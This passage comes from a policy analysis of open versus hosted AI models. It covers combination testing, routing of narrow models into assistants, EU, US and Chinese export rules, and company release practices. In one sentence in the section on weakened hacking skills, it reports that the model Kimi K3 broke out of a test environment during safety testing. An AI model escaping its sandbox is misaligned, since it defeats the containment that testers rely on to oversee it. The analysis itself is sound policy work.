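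A reasonable minimum would be to test a new part with the strongest open base model it fits and with the same developer's earlier releases. A company could afford the computing. Sukhbaatar and colleagues spent about 23% of 926 GPU-days on joint training, or about 213 days on one chip. At an illustrative $2 per hour, this would cost about $10,000. Paying experts to run and interpret the tests could easily cost more. These costs might deter a graduate student from giving away a useful module.

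The order of release is also unfair to later developers. If three harmless modules are already public and a fourth would complete a dangerous combination, the fourth developer has to pay for the tests and may have to withhold its work, although it did nothing different from the others. Assessors can't avoid this by testing earlier, because the later modules don't exist yet. They could leave a safety margin when they approve the first few modules, but that would keep some closed because of combinations that might never happen.

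Combination tests would be easier to justify if they covered only dangerous abilities. A new part's effect on general ability wouldn't matter much, since most of that ability would come from a base model that people can already download. A module trained on poetry wouldn't need the tests, but one trained on virology would need testing with the best compatible general model, particularly if that model's developer had filtered virology out of its training data.

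## Routing many narrow models into one assistant

People can also combine models without changing their weights, by putting a program in front of them. A router sends each request to one model. A planner, or orchestrator, divides a task into steps, sends each step to a model or tool, and uses the result to decide what to do next. If someone photographs a French menu and asks which dishes contain nuts, a planner could send the photo to a text reader, the text to a translator, and the translation to a language model.

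These models exchange only inputs and outputs, so they can have different designs and publishers, and some can be hosted. The same pool can include a bird identifier and a speech transcriber, even though nobody could usefully merge them.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that broad ability doesn't require a single broad system. He described AI as a collection of services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. He argued that a large enough collection would amount to general intelligence.

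His main analogy is the division of labour. A chemical company needs experts in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but they can train separately because each needs little of what the others know. Managers coordinate them without mastering all four subjects.

Drexler also suggested how to match tasks to services. A neural network can represent both as vectors (lists of numbers) and choose the service whose vector points in the most similar direction. Suppose a request has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a legal service has (1, 0) and a translation service has (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives the similarity:

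legal: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

translation: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

The request therefore goes to the translator. Real vectors have many more entries, but Drexler cites a method that searches over ten million of them in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the system can have a development service build one.

If Drexler is right, an open tier of narrow models could become a general assistant without anyone publishing a general-purpose model. That possibility didn't count against his plan, which was mainly meant to avoid the dangers of self-modifying agents, but he did list empowering bad actors among the plan's risks.

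His services are also narrow only in the task they perform. He imagined a translator that draws on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. If its developer published the weights, others might be able to fine-tune it to use that knowledge for other tasks, so an assessor shouldn't treat it like a model that only identifies birds.

In 2019 Drexler found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Developers have since built single models that cover much of it, and most routing experiments use pools of these general models.

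### Choosing a model

Many routers choose the model with the highest value of

predicted quality − λ × predicted cost

where λ is the price that the operator puts on cost. Suppose a small model has an 80% chance of answering correctly for 0.1 cents, and a large one has a 95% chance for 5 cents. With λ at 0.01 per cent spent, the small model scores 0.799 and the large one 0.90, so the router picks the large one. With λ at 0.05, they score 0.795 and 0.70, and it picks the small one.

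On a very hard request, if the small model has only a 2% chance of success and the stronger one 6%, this rule picks the small model even at the lower price. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) object in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* that users would probably want the stronger model to try.

Developers usually collect training data for a router by running every candidate model on every training question and grading the answers. *LLMRouter* (2026) points out that this makes the data expensive. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected about 390,000 answers from 33 models, using roughly $2,800 in API fees and 1,000 hours of GPU time. The router itself can be tiny. One method groups similar questions into 64 clusters and sends each cluster to the model that did best on it, without training a neural network.

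RouteLLM, an early router from 2024, chooses between one strong model and one weak one. It learns from people's preferences between answers to estimate the chance that people would prefer the strong model's answer, and by default it uses the strong model if that chance is above 50%. *RouterArena* (2025), a comparison of routers, ranked RouteLLM ninth overall, with first place for cost relative to the best possible choices and tenth for accuracy.

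### Perfect routers and real ones

Researchers compare routers with an oracle, an imaginary router that picks a model with the right answer whenever any model has it. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that an oracle would make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model, or match its quality at 85% lower cost.

An oracle's score can overstate what routing could achieve, because the oracle selects models using the correct answers. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions by independent coin tosses. At least one is right 75% of the time, so the oracle scores 75%, but a router that chooses before seeing the answers will average only 50%.

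*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) measured the difference with eight small language models. On a test of general knowledge, the best single model scored 60.7% and the oracle 91.3%, but the best practical router gained only 2.3 points over the single model. Across four tests, the best routers recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. After correcting for having picked the best of several routers, the researchers couldn't rule out a true gain of zero.

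Results with larger models are mixed. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 alone, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was one of the models it could choose.

Wang and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations. All did worse than a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, by about 1 to 10.5 percentage points. They found that even a router given the true difficulty of each question would gain at most one point from having more than two models. This suggests that routing adds little when a good general model is available, but it is much weaker evidence about pools in which each model can do only one thing.

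### Specialists that are still general

The specialists in these studies are mostly general language models with extra training. Li and colleagues' pool of 20 small models included ones adapted for medicine, finance and programming. Compared with Qwen3-8B, the general model with the best average score, they did as follows:

| Test | Specialist | Specialist's score (%) | Qwen3-8B's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
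| Medical exam questions | UltraMedical | 68.5 | 79.2 |
| Financial reports | Fin-R1 | 68.7 | 74.5 |
| Short programming exercises | Qwen-Coder | 76.0 | 54.7 |
| Programming contest problems | Qwen-Coder | 27.9 | 67.7 |

The medical specialist scored barely higher than the 68.3% of Llama 3.1, the general model it came from. Fin-R1, the finance model, tied for first place with Qwen-Coder on another programming test. A model's name is therefore a poor guide to its abilities for both routers and regulators.

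Qwen3-8B averaged about 69% across all 15 tests. Picking the best model for each test would have raised the average only to about 73%. Wang and colleagues also found that a statistical model that gave each AI model a single ability score predicted results nearly as well as one that allowed for specialities.

Routing among truly narrow models might often be easier than routing among general language models, since a photograph can't go to a speech transcriber. But mistakes would be more serious, because a bird identifier can't answer a request for legal advice, whereas a general language model may still give a good answer to a misrouted request.

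### Twenty steps with specialists

The cost of those mistakes grows with the length of a task. Suppose that a task has 20 independent steps and that one failure ruins it. A general-purpose model gets each step right 97% of the time, so it finishes the whole task with probability

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

Specialists get 99% of steps right, but only if the router picks the right one. If it does so with probability r and every misrouted step fails, the chance of finishing is

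(0.99 × r)²⁰

The specialists match the generalist when 0.99 × r = 0.97, so r must be about 98%. This threshold is the same for tasks of any length, but falling short of it matters more on longer tasks.

The calculation changes if the models in the pool can do some of one another's work. If a misrouted step succeeds with probability m, the success rate per step is 0.99r + m(1 − r). The last column below uses m = 0.9, which might suit a pool of general models with different strengths:

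| Routing accuracy | Chance of finishing if misrouted steps always fail | Chance of finishing if 90% of misrouted steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 82% |
| 98% | 55% | 79% |
| 95% | 29% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 68% |

With m = 0.9, the specialists need only about 78% routing accuracy to match the generalist. Success with a pool of general models is therefore weak evidence that narrow ones would work.

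Nobody seems to have measured whether routers reach 98% with truly narrow models. Results from Li and colleagues hint that they may not, since one of the leading routers got only 24.6% right on questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer. However, those questions were hard for nearly every model, while choosing between a transcriber and a chess engine is usually simple.

Retries would help both systems. If each could detect its failures and try once more, with independent results, the specialists at 95% routing accuracy would finish 93% of tasks and the generalist 98%. But a router might make the same mistake twice. Some failures are also harder to detect than others, since a legal summary can't be run against tests the way a program can.

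The example also assumes that the planner divides the task correctly, because even a perfect translation model doesn't help if the planner leaves out the translation step.

### Where the generality sits

HuggingGPT, a research system from 2023, used ChatGPT to plan a task, choose models from Hugging Face by their descriptions, and write up the results. Many of those models were narrow, such as ones that detect objects in pictures, but ChatGPT was a general-purpose model hosted by OpenAI. A rule that confined general models to hosted access would have left the planning under OpenAI's control.

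A small open planner would be harder to control. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Nvidia, cites earlier work by Nvidia researchers arguing that small language models are often powerful enough for agents and much cheaper. The ToolOrchestra team tested the idea by training Orchestrator-8B, an eight-billion-parameter planner, from Qwen3-8B. For each task, it repeatedly reasons about the next step, calls a tool or another model, and reads the result, for up to 50 turns. Its training rewarded correct answers, low cost, speed and following the user's tool preferences.

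They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects:

| System | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with basic tools, such as web search and code | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with basic tools and other models, including GPT-5 | 30.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B with the same tools and models | 37.1 |
| Orchestrator-8B with a new pool that lacked GPT-5 | 22.0 |
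| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 |

Orchestrator-8B slightly outscored GPT-5, and over two sets of tests it cost about 9 cents per question instead of 30. But most of the improvement over Qwen3-8B came from access to stronger models, which raised the score by about 26 points. Training the planner added another 6.5. On a separate test of using tools to help customers, Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps. Even the new pool contained Claude Opus 4.1, another leading hosted model of the time. The study therefore shows that a small model can coordinate strong general ones, but not whether it could get similar results from narrow ones.

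Planning also seems to be a separate skill from answering questions. GPT-5 scored 21.2% as a planner with the full pool of models, well below its score with basic tools, because it tended to hand work to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

Whether a tier rule can restrict the planner depends on the rule's criterion. A capability test would probably let a developer publish Qwen3-8B, because it could answer hardly any of these questions alone. A strict generality criterion might keep it closed, but would then also close many other small models that people run at home.

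A person can do the planning instead of an AI model. A museum, for example, could write a fixed script that transcribes recorded interviews, translates them and reads the translations aloud. No tier rule could withhold the generality here, because it comes from the person who wrote the script. But such a script handles only the tasks its author foresaw, and a novice may not know how to divide up an unfamiliar task, so narrow models would add most for people who already understand the work.

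### Rules for models and rules for systems

A model-level rule decides whether a developer may publish certain weights. A system-level rule applies to the assembled assistant and to whoever operates it:

| | Model-level rule | System-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before publication | Before or during use |
| Who has to comply | The model's developer | Whoever assembles or operates the system |
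| What assessors test | One set of weights | The models, planner, tools and permissions together |
| Main weakness | Later combinations may be more capable | Private systems are hard to find |

A system-level rule fits the facts better, because assessors can test what the assistant does, including how long it works without supervision. It also means that the publisher of a bird identifier isn't responsible for every system that might include it. But an operator can change a system daily. Replacing the pool cut Orchestrator-8B's score from 37.1% to 22.0% with no change to the planner, and a better pool could raise it just as abruptly. An approval would therefore have to specify which changes require a new test.

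The rule would also be hard to enforce against someone who runs downloaded models at home. Even when a system uses hosted models, harmless components can be combined into a harmful system, and a host that handles only one step may not be able to tell.

A model-level rule could extend combination tests from merged models to routed systems by adding each new model to a standard open system and measuring the improvement. Shihab and colleagues prove that when a perfect router picks one model to answer each question, the number of additional wrong answers a given model could correct stays the same or shrinks as the pool it joins grows. Suppose that one specialist could correct 10 of a general model's wrong answers, a second could correct 8, and 5 of these are the same. If the first is already in the pool, the second adds only 3.

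This would reassure a regulator if every task needed only one answer, because each new model would add less than the last. But on tasks with several steps, a later model can add more than the earlier ones did. If a task needs three specialists and the pool has only two of them, the system always fails. If each specialist succeeds 99% of the time, adding the third raises the success rate from zero to about 97%. A test on single questions would not show this jump, so assessors would have to test whole tasks.

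Using both kinds of rule would be sensible. Companies that sell assistants to the public could be responsible for the whole system, whichever models it contains. Developers of models in dangerous fields could test them on complete tasks, inside the best open system available, before publishing the weights.

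## Laws, draft rules and company practice

Governments already sort AI models into tiers, but mostly to decide how much paperwork a developer has to do or whether it needs an export licence. The main rules in the European Union, the United States and China don't forbid developers from publishing capable general-purpose models. Most developers that keep such models behind hosted access do so by choice.

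### Lighter duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four basic duties. They must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer is exempt from the first two if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The copyright and training-data duties still apply because the weights don't show what the developer trained the model on.

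Many open-weight models don't qualify for this exemption. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission ruled out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that set extra conditions for companies with very many users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

Developers also lose the exemption if their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took

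6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

so it would lose the exemption even with a more permissive licence.

A developer that meets these duties can still publish an upper-tier model, but some of the duties suit open weights poorly. Protecting a model from theft achieves little once anyone can download it, and later fixes won't reach every copy. The Commission can demand that a developer withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but this would mainly remove it from official download pages.

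### An American rule that never took effect

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule on AI chips and model weights. Companies could need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Published weights were exempt regardless of training compute.

This created an odd incentive to release weights openly. A developer might need a licence to give its weights to a single foreign customer but could release them to everyone without one, because American export law generally doesn't control technology that is already public.

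The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since foreign buyers could already download something better. This exemption relied on marginal-risk reasoning and had the same problem of a rising baseline, because one powerful open release from any country would have lifted the controls on every weaker closed model.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. ChinaTalk points out that the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also appears in California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, and in China's new draft.

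The 2025 rule covered only the transfer of weights, but the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 also stopped foreigners from using two hosted models. The department withdrew the order by early July, as Shenzhen's trade promotion centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026) noted. The order applied to named models from one company, so it gave other developers no general threshold to plan around.

### Selective bans on Chinese models

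The American debate then turned to Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models on national security grounds to banning them all. The Decoder adds that even Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks. That weakens the argument for banning Kimi K3 over its hacking ability, though the same might not be true of its successors.

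The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions, although OpenAI had signed the industry letter defending open weights and Anthropic's chief executive publicly denied wanting a ban. Cheaper Chinese models put pressure on both companies' prices. Supporters of openness have commercial interests too, since Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services.

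A ban on named models could stop American cloud companies from hosting them and American businesses from using them, but it would do little to stop someone from running a copy at home. Officials would also have to decide whether a version fine-tuned by an American company still counted as the banned model, and consider each new release separately.

The administration doesn't seem to have settled the matter quickly. In mid-October, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) still described American sanctions on the Chinese AI industry as "potential".

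### What China proposes to license

In July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and others to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, both open and closed. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, pointed out in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the government already had the power to limit open releases. He took the lack of limits as a sign that officials weren't worried enough about security to block such releases.

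On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology then formally proposed, in Announcement 48, adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI. Six of these would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to a guide to the changes by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026). China has used this list in disputes over software before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American assets to an American company.

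The most important entry for open weights covers the core technology of large models. This includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making the model train or run faster. Exporting any of these would require a licence if the model met just one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
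- It ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

The Straits Times reported that the limit on parameters would apply to models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as information that might endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. But *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Akin, lists the data test and the size test separately, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal also treat them as separate. On the lawyers' reading, a model with two trillion parameters would need a licence even if its developer had used no important data to train it.

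The data test can also apply to small models. China would ban the export of models trained on "core data", its most sensitive category, and require a licence for those trained on important data. There would be an exception if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data used, provided that the developer took safety precautions, the model didn't reproduce the data, and the data hadn't substantially improved the ability to develop core technologies in its field. Models trained on important data that anyone could lawfully obtain would also be exempt from this test. A model's tier could therefore depend on its training data, regardless of how broad, capable or dangerous the model was.

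Other entries are closer to a hazard criterion. China's draft would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it met certain performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence for AI that helps people find software flaws. The draft would also ban exports of high-performance agents used in those same settings, and require a licence for technology for planning tasks, using tools and coordinating several agents above specified levels. An agent could therefore be restricted even if its underlying model was too small to meet the size test.

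### Selling access or handing over the weights

Whether a restricted model needs a licence would depend on how its developer offered it abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal compare four ways of doing this:

| How the developer offers the model | What the foreign user receives | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| API, website or app running in China | The model's answers | No licence |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | A working copy | Licence |
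| The developer's own cloud service abroad | The model's answers | Export controls apply, but an automatic licence may be available |
| A lightweight version on a phone or computer | A smaller model on the user's device | No licence |

Delivering the weights would count as an export even if the developer kept the intellectual property, because the customer could run the model. Moving the weights to the developer's own servers abroad would count too, though the ministry considers this less risky.

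The exception for lightweight versions is unclear because the ministry hasn't defined them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on calling something an on-device model. A distilled model can be small but capable, so if the final rule had no test of ability, a developer might be free to export a capable small model while needing a licence for a larger, weaker one.

The draft favours hosted access, as tiered openness does, but for a different reason. This entry seems intended to keep the technology in China, and ChinaTalk groups it with the controls that mainly protect intellectual property. A foreign criminal could still send requests to a restricted Chinese model without anyone needing an export licence. The entry wouldn't require developers to vet foreign users or monitor what they do, so it falls well short of structured access.

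### How open releases would work

The draft doesn't ban open weights. It excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. For new open-source releases, the ministry has promised automatic licensing, which would let developers export the technology once they had registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

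It isn't clear how easy this would be in practice. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent Chinese developers' work with global cloud companies to offer their best open models abroad (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

The two provisions are also slightly circular. Publishing a model makes it public, which would exempt it from the controls, but the first publication also sends it abroad. The most natural reading is that the developer would need an automatic licence for the first release, and later copies would need none.

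The licence could become the basis for a closed tier if officials can delay or refuse filings, but if they approve every one, it would be little more than a notification and wouldn't keep any model closed.

According to Akin, automatic licensing would be available only for restricted technologies, not banned ones. A model that counted as malicious-code technology could not get an automatic license for its first release. Developers would therefore have good reason to remove a capable model's most dangerous hacking abilities before publishing it.

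### The duty already in force

The licences and bans are only proposals, but Announcement 48's registration rule took effect at once, on 16 October. Chinese companies must now register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, and the rule also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must declare the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal.

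This duty covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can add other transactions. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

It is less clear whether a developer must register before uploading weights for anyone to download. An open licence lets people abroad use the model, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example of an export that requires registration. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Akin considers the scope of the duty unsettled. Companies must judge for themselves whether it applies, so a cautious developer would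 probably register.

ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the list came with interim registration, and suggests the government wants better data before it decides what to license. The filings should show how many exports the new rules would affect, and could also show which developers plan to publish large models.

The consultation closed on 15 November, but the rules seem to have still been a draft in early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a notice posted on 1 December by the Korean law firm Yulchon, says that the government will set the final scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also refers to a proposed amendment. This evidence isn't conclusive, because law firms sometimes write such notices well before they appear. For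 example, Akin's notice is dated 20 November but lists the 15 November deadline as still to come.

### Which models cross the lines

Very few Chinese models would meet the size conditions. ChinaTalk compared them with Epoch AI's estimates as of 20 October:

| Condition | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP | None known |
| At least two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
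| World's top ten | Depends on the ranking |

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would probably meet the ranking condition too. In July it ranked third in overall intelligence on tests by the company Artificial Analysis, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). But Moonshot has already published its weights, so the exclusion for public technology would exempt it, and the draft is more likely to affect its successors.

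The compute condition is unlikely to matter soon. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B uses about 95 billion parameters at a time, so reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would require training it on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

or more than ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Chinese developers are also short of chips. Their largest training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, are a fifth of the way to China's line but twice the EU's. The same model could therefore face the EU's full duties for systemic risk without coming close to China's compute limit.

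DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.AI have models with around one trillion parameters or more, so their next ones could pass two trillion. According to ChinaTalk, developers have an incentive to rush out larger models before the rule becomes final. They could also design models to stay just below the limit.

A developer's choice would depend on how automatic the licence was. If approval took a day, filling in a form would be much easier than redesigning a model, but a slightly smaller model would look attractive if approval took months. In September, before the draft appeared, Alibaba said it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters.

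So far there is little evidence that developers are limiting the size of their models to avoid a licence. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) reported that iFlytek published Spark-X2.6, with 293 billion parameters, six days after the draft. China Telecom's open-weight Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). Each is about a seventh of the limit, far smaller than it would need to be to avoid a licence.

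The government could also change the limit. In answers to reporters reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry says it will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. This would prevent the list from restricting obsolete models, but companies training a model now can't be sure which limit will apply when they finish.

### Company portfolios

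Many large developers have arranged their own models in tiers:

| Company | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its leading GPT models | gpt-oss and Whisper |
| Google | Gemini | Gemma |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer |
| Alibaba | Its latest flagship Qwen model | Many other Qwen models |

Companies don't generally decide which models to release openly by how narrow they are. Whisper is narrow, but gpt-oss and Gemma are general-purpose language models. Their developers released those two openly because they are weaker than the best models the developers sell.

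As with GPT-3, both safety concerns and commercial interest could explain this pattern. A company that publishes a weaker model can attract developers without losing many paying customers. These portfolios are evidence that companies can run a two-tier system, but they are little evidence of why companies chose it.

The timing of a company's decisions sometimes helps to show whether strategy or government pressure was behind them. When Alibaba first kept its best model closed, in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI went on publishing theirs, so Webster attributed Alibaba's decision to company strategy. In July, Alibaba announced that it would publish a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, but by November it had introduced a new flagship model without publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. The draft export rules may have influenced this later decision, but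 they can't explain the one in spring, which came six months earlier.

Anthropic gave up potential sales when it kept Mythos Preview out of general release, which makes its safety explanation fairly convincing. A company that withholds a model's weights but sells access to anyone gives up much less. It may still be worried about misuse, but it would probably withhold the weights even if it weren't.

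Publishing weights can be good business too. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gave up revenue but gained users' trust and worldwide adoption. In March 2026, Alibaba's models had more user-made variants on Hugging Face than Google's and Meta's combined. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights and also sells hosted access to it, at a third of the price of Anthropic's Fable 5. Few customers have enough chips to run such a large model, so Moonshot can still expect many to pay for access.

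Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, has encouraged other companies to release models openly. In March 2026 it brought together developers including Mistral AI, Perplexity and Thinking Machines to build open frontier models.

### Releasing a model with weaker hacking skills

Developers can weaken a model's dangerous ability and release the rest instead of withholding the whole model. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at cyberattacks and better at defence. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

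Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, a small version of the defender-first window.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a safety reason, saying that the cyber abilities of AI models, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. Some evidence supports his concern. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites.

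But the releases came within weeks of a draft that would ban exports of AI capable of attacking critical infrastructure. A developer that only wanted to comply with the coming rules would have made much the same changes as one worried about misuse. Z.AI took its precautions before the draft but after the ministry's reported meetings with companies, so even those precautions may not have been entirely voluntary. More pressure may follow, because China's main economic planning body said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

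The reductions are useful only if they last. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, thinks removing material about cyberattacks from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well, but he doesn't claim it eliminates the risk. Filtering is probably less effective against hacking skills than against biological knowledge, and it may weaken a model's ability to help with defence as well as attack.

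Ding and Anderson give no figures for how much ability the companies removed or how much of it fine-tuning could restore. An assessor would need both before moving such a model into the open tier. If a few thousand dollars of extra training brought the hacking skills back, the reduction would stop only casual misuse.

A developer could also keep the full-strength version behind structured access and offer it to vetted defenders. The published and hosted versions would need different weights, unlike Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which share the same weights.

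## Open-source advocates' objections to a narrow open tier

Advocates of open models usually argue against licences, export controls and bans rather than against tiered openness by name. Most of their objections also apply to tiered openness, especially to a rule that would let developers publish only narrow models.

### The July 2026 letter

The industry letter of July 2026, reproduced in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has the widest support of any recent statement of the open-source advocates' case. Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), reports that Microsoft organised the letter and sees it as an attempt to stop the US government from banning or limiting open models on safety grounds. It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, the research group EleutherAI, chipmakers, cloud companies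 and start-ups.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They still think prohibition is the wrong response. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, and to avoid "premature restrictions", but they don't specify when a restriction would no longer be premature.

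Many of the companies that oppose a ban on Chinese models would also lose money from one. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Nvidia will need new customers if OpenAI and Anthropic start using their own chips, and companies that run open models could be those customers. Replit builds products on other companies' models, so it benefits when those models get cheaper. OpenAI may be more worried about officials deciding which models it can sell.

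Anthropic, on the other side, also has a financial interest, because it would face less competition if the US banned products from the Chinese developers that distill its models. It has campaigned against those developers, and in *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) accuses it of regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules in a company's favour. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, covers open models and signed the letter. Because both sides have so much money at stake, the number of signatures is weak evidence about who is right.

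### Narrow models that start as general ones

A clinic that wants a model to summarise its notes will rarely train one from scratch, because it can download a general-purpose model and fine-tune it on medical text for a small fraction of the cost. If developers could no longer publish general models, people who make specialised models would have no new ones to start from.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay, argues that the people who use a model in a particular field understand better than researchers at a large technology company what it needs to do. It counts over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Lambert adds that a growing number of American companies host and fine-tune open models, and that their products depend on those models continuing to improve.

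The counts are rough. In September 2026 the Spanish technology site Xataka reported 151,448 for Qwen, 2.6 times as many as for Meta. That implies about 58,000 for Meta, less than half the figure from a year earlier, so the two sources must be counting differently. Even the lower figures suggest that many people build on general models.

The best reply is that nobody can withdraw the general models already released. The clinic could go on fine-tuning GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 for years. Some narrow models, such as bird identifiers, can be built without a general language model. A company with a closed general model could also publish narrow versions of it, or let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. However, the company would then decide which trades and languages were worth serving.

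A narrow open tier would probably decline slowly. A model for legal work built in 2030 on a 2026 base might work, but it would be worse than one built on a current base. This is a serious objection to restricting models by generality, but a much weaker one to restricting them by hazard, because developers could still publish any general model that passed the hazard tests. Regulators who preferred to restrict by generality could reduce the damage by regularly raising the capability threshold below which general models stay open.

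### What small models can teach researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic have justified building powerful models partly by arguing that nobody can understand the risks of AI without access to the best systems. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, uses the same argument against closed models. Howard would like specialists in computer security and biological weapons everywhere to be able to study the best models, rather than only a few people at a company.

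Safety researchers already rely on extrapolating from small models, as in O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering training data. If developers could publish only narrow models, outside researchers would have to extrapolate more often.

The essay in AI Frontiers concedes that people increasingly understand the risks of models behind the frontier, while the risks of the most capable models may be unfamiliar. Unfamiliar risks are a good reason to let more people examine a model, but also to delay publishing it until someone has examined it.

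Özcan and colleagues' proposal to let vetted researchers download a restricted model would meet much of this objection. Few researchers would lose anything in practice from the restriction, since most university groups don't have enough chips to run a model like Kimi K3. But vetting favours people at established institutions who can describe their project in advance. A student who notices something odd while using a model for another purpose would never have applied for access. Researchers would also need a guarantee that the developer couldn't stop them from publishing embarrassing results.

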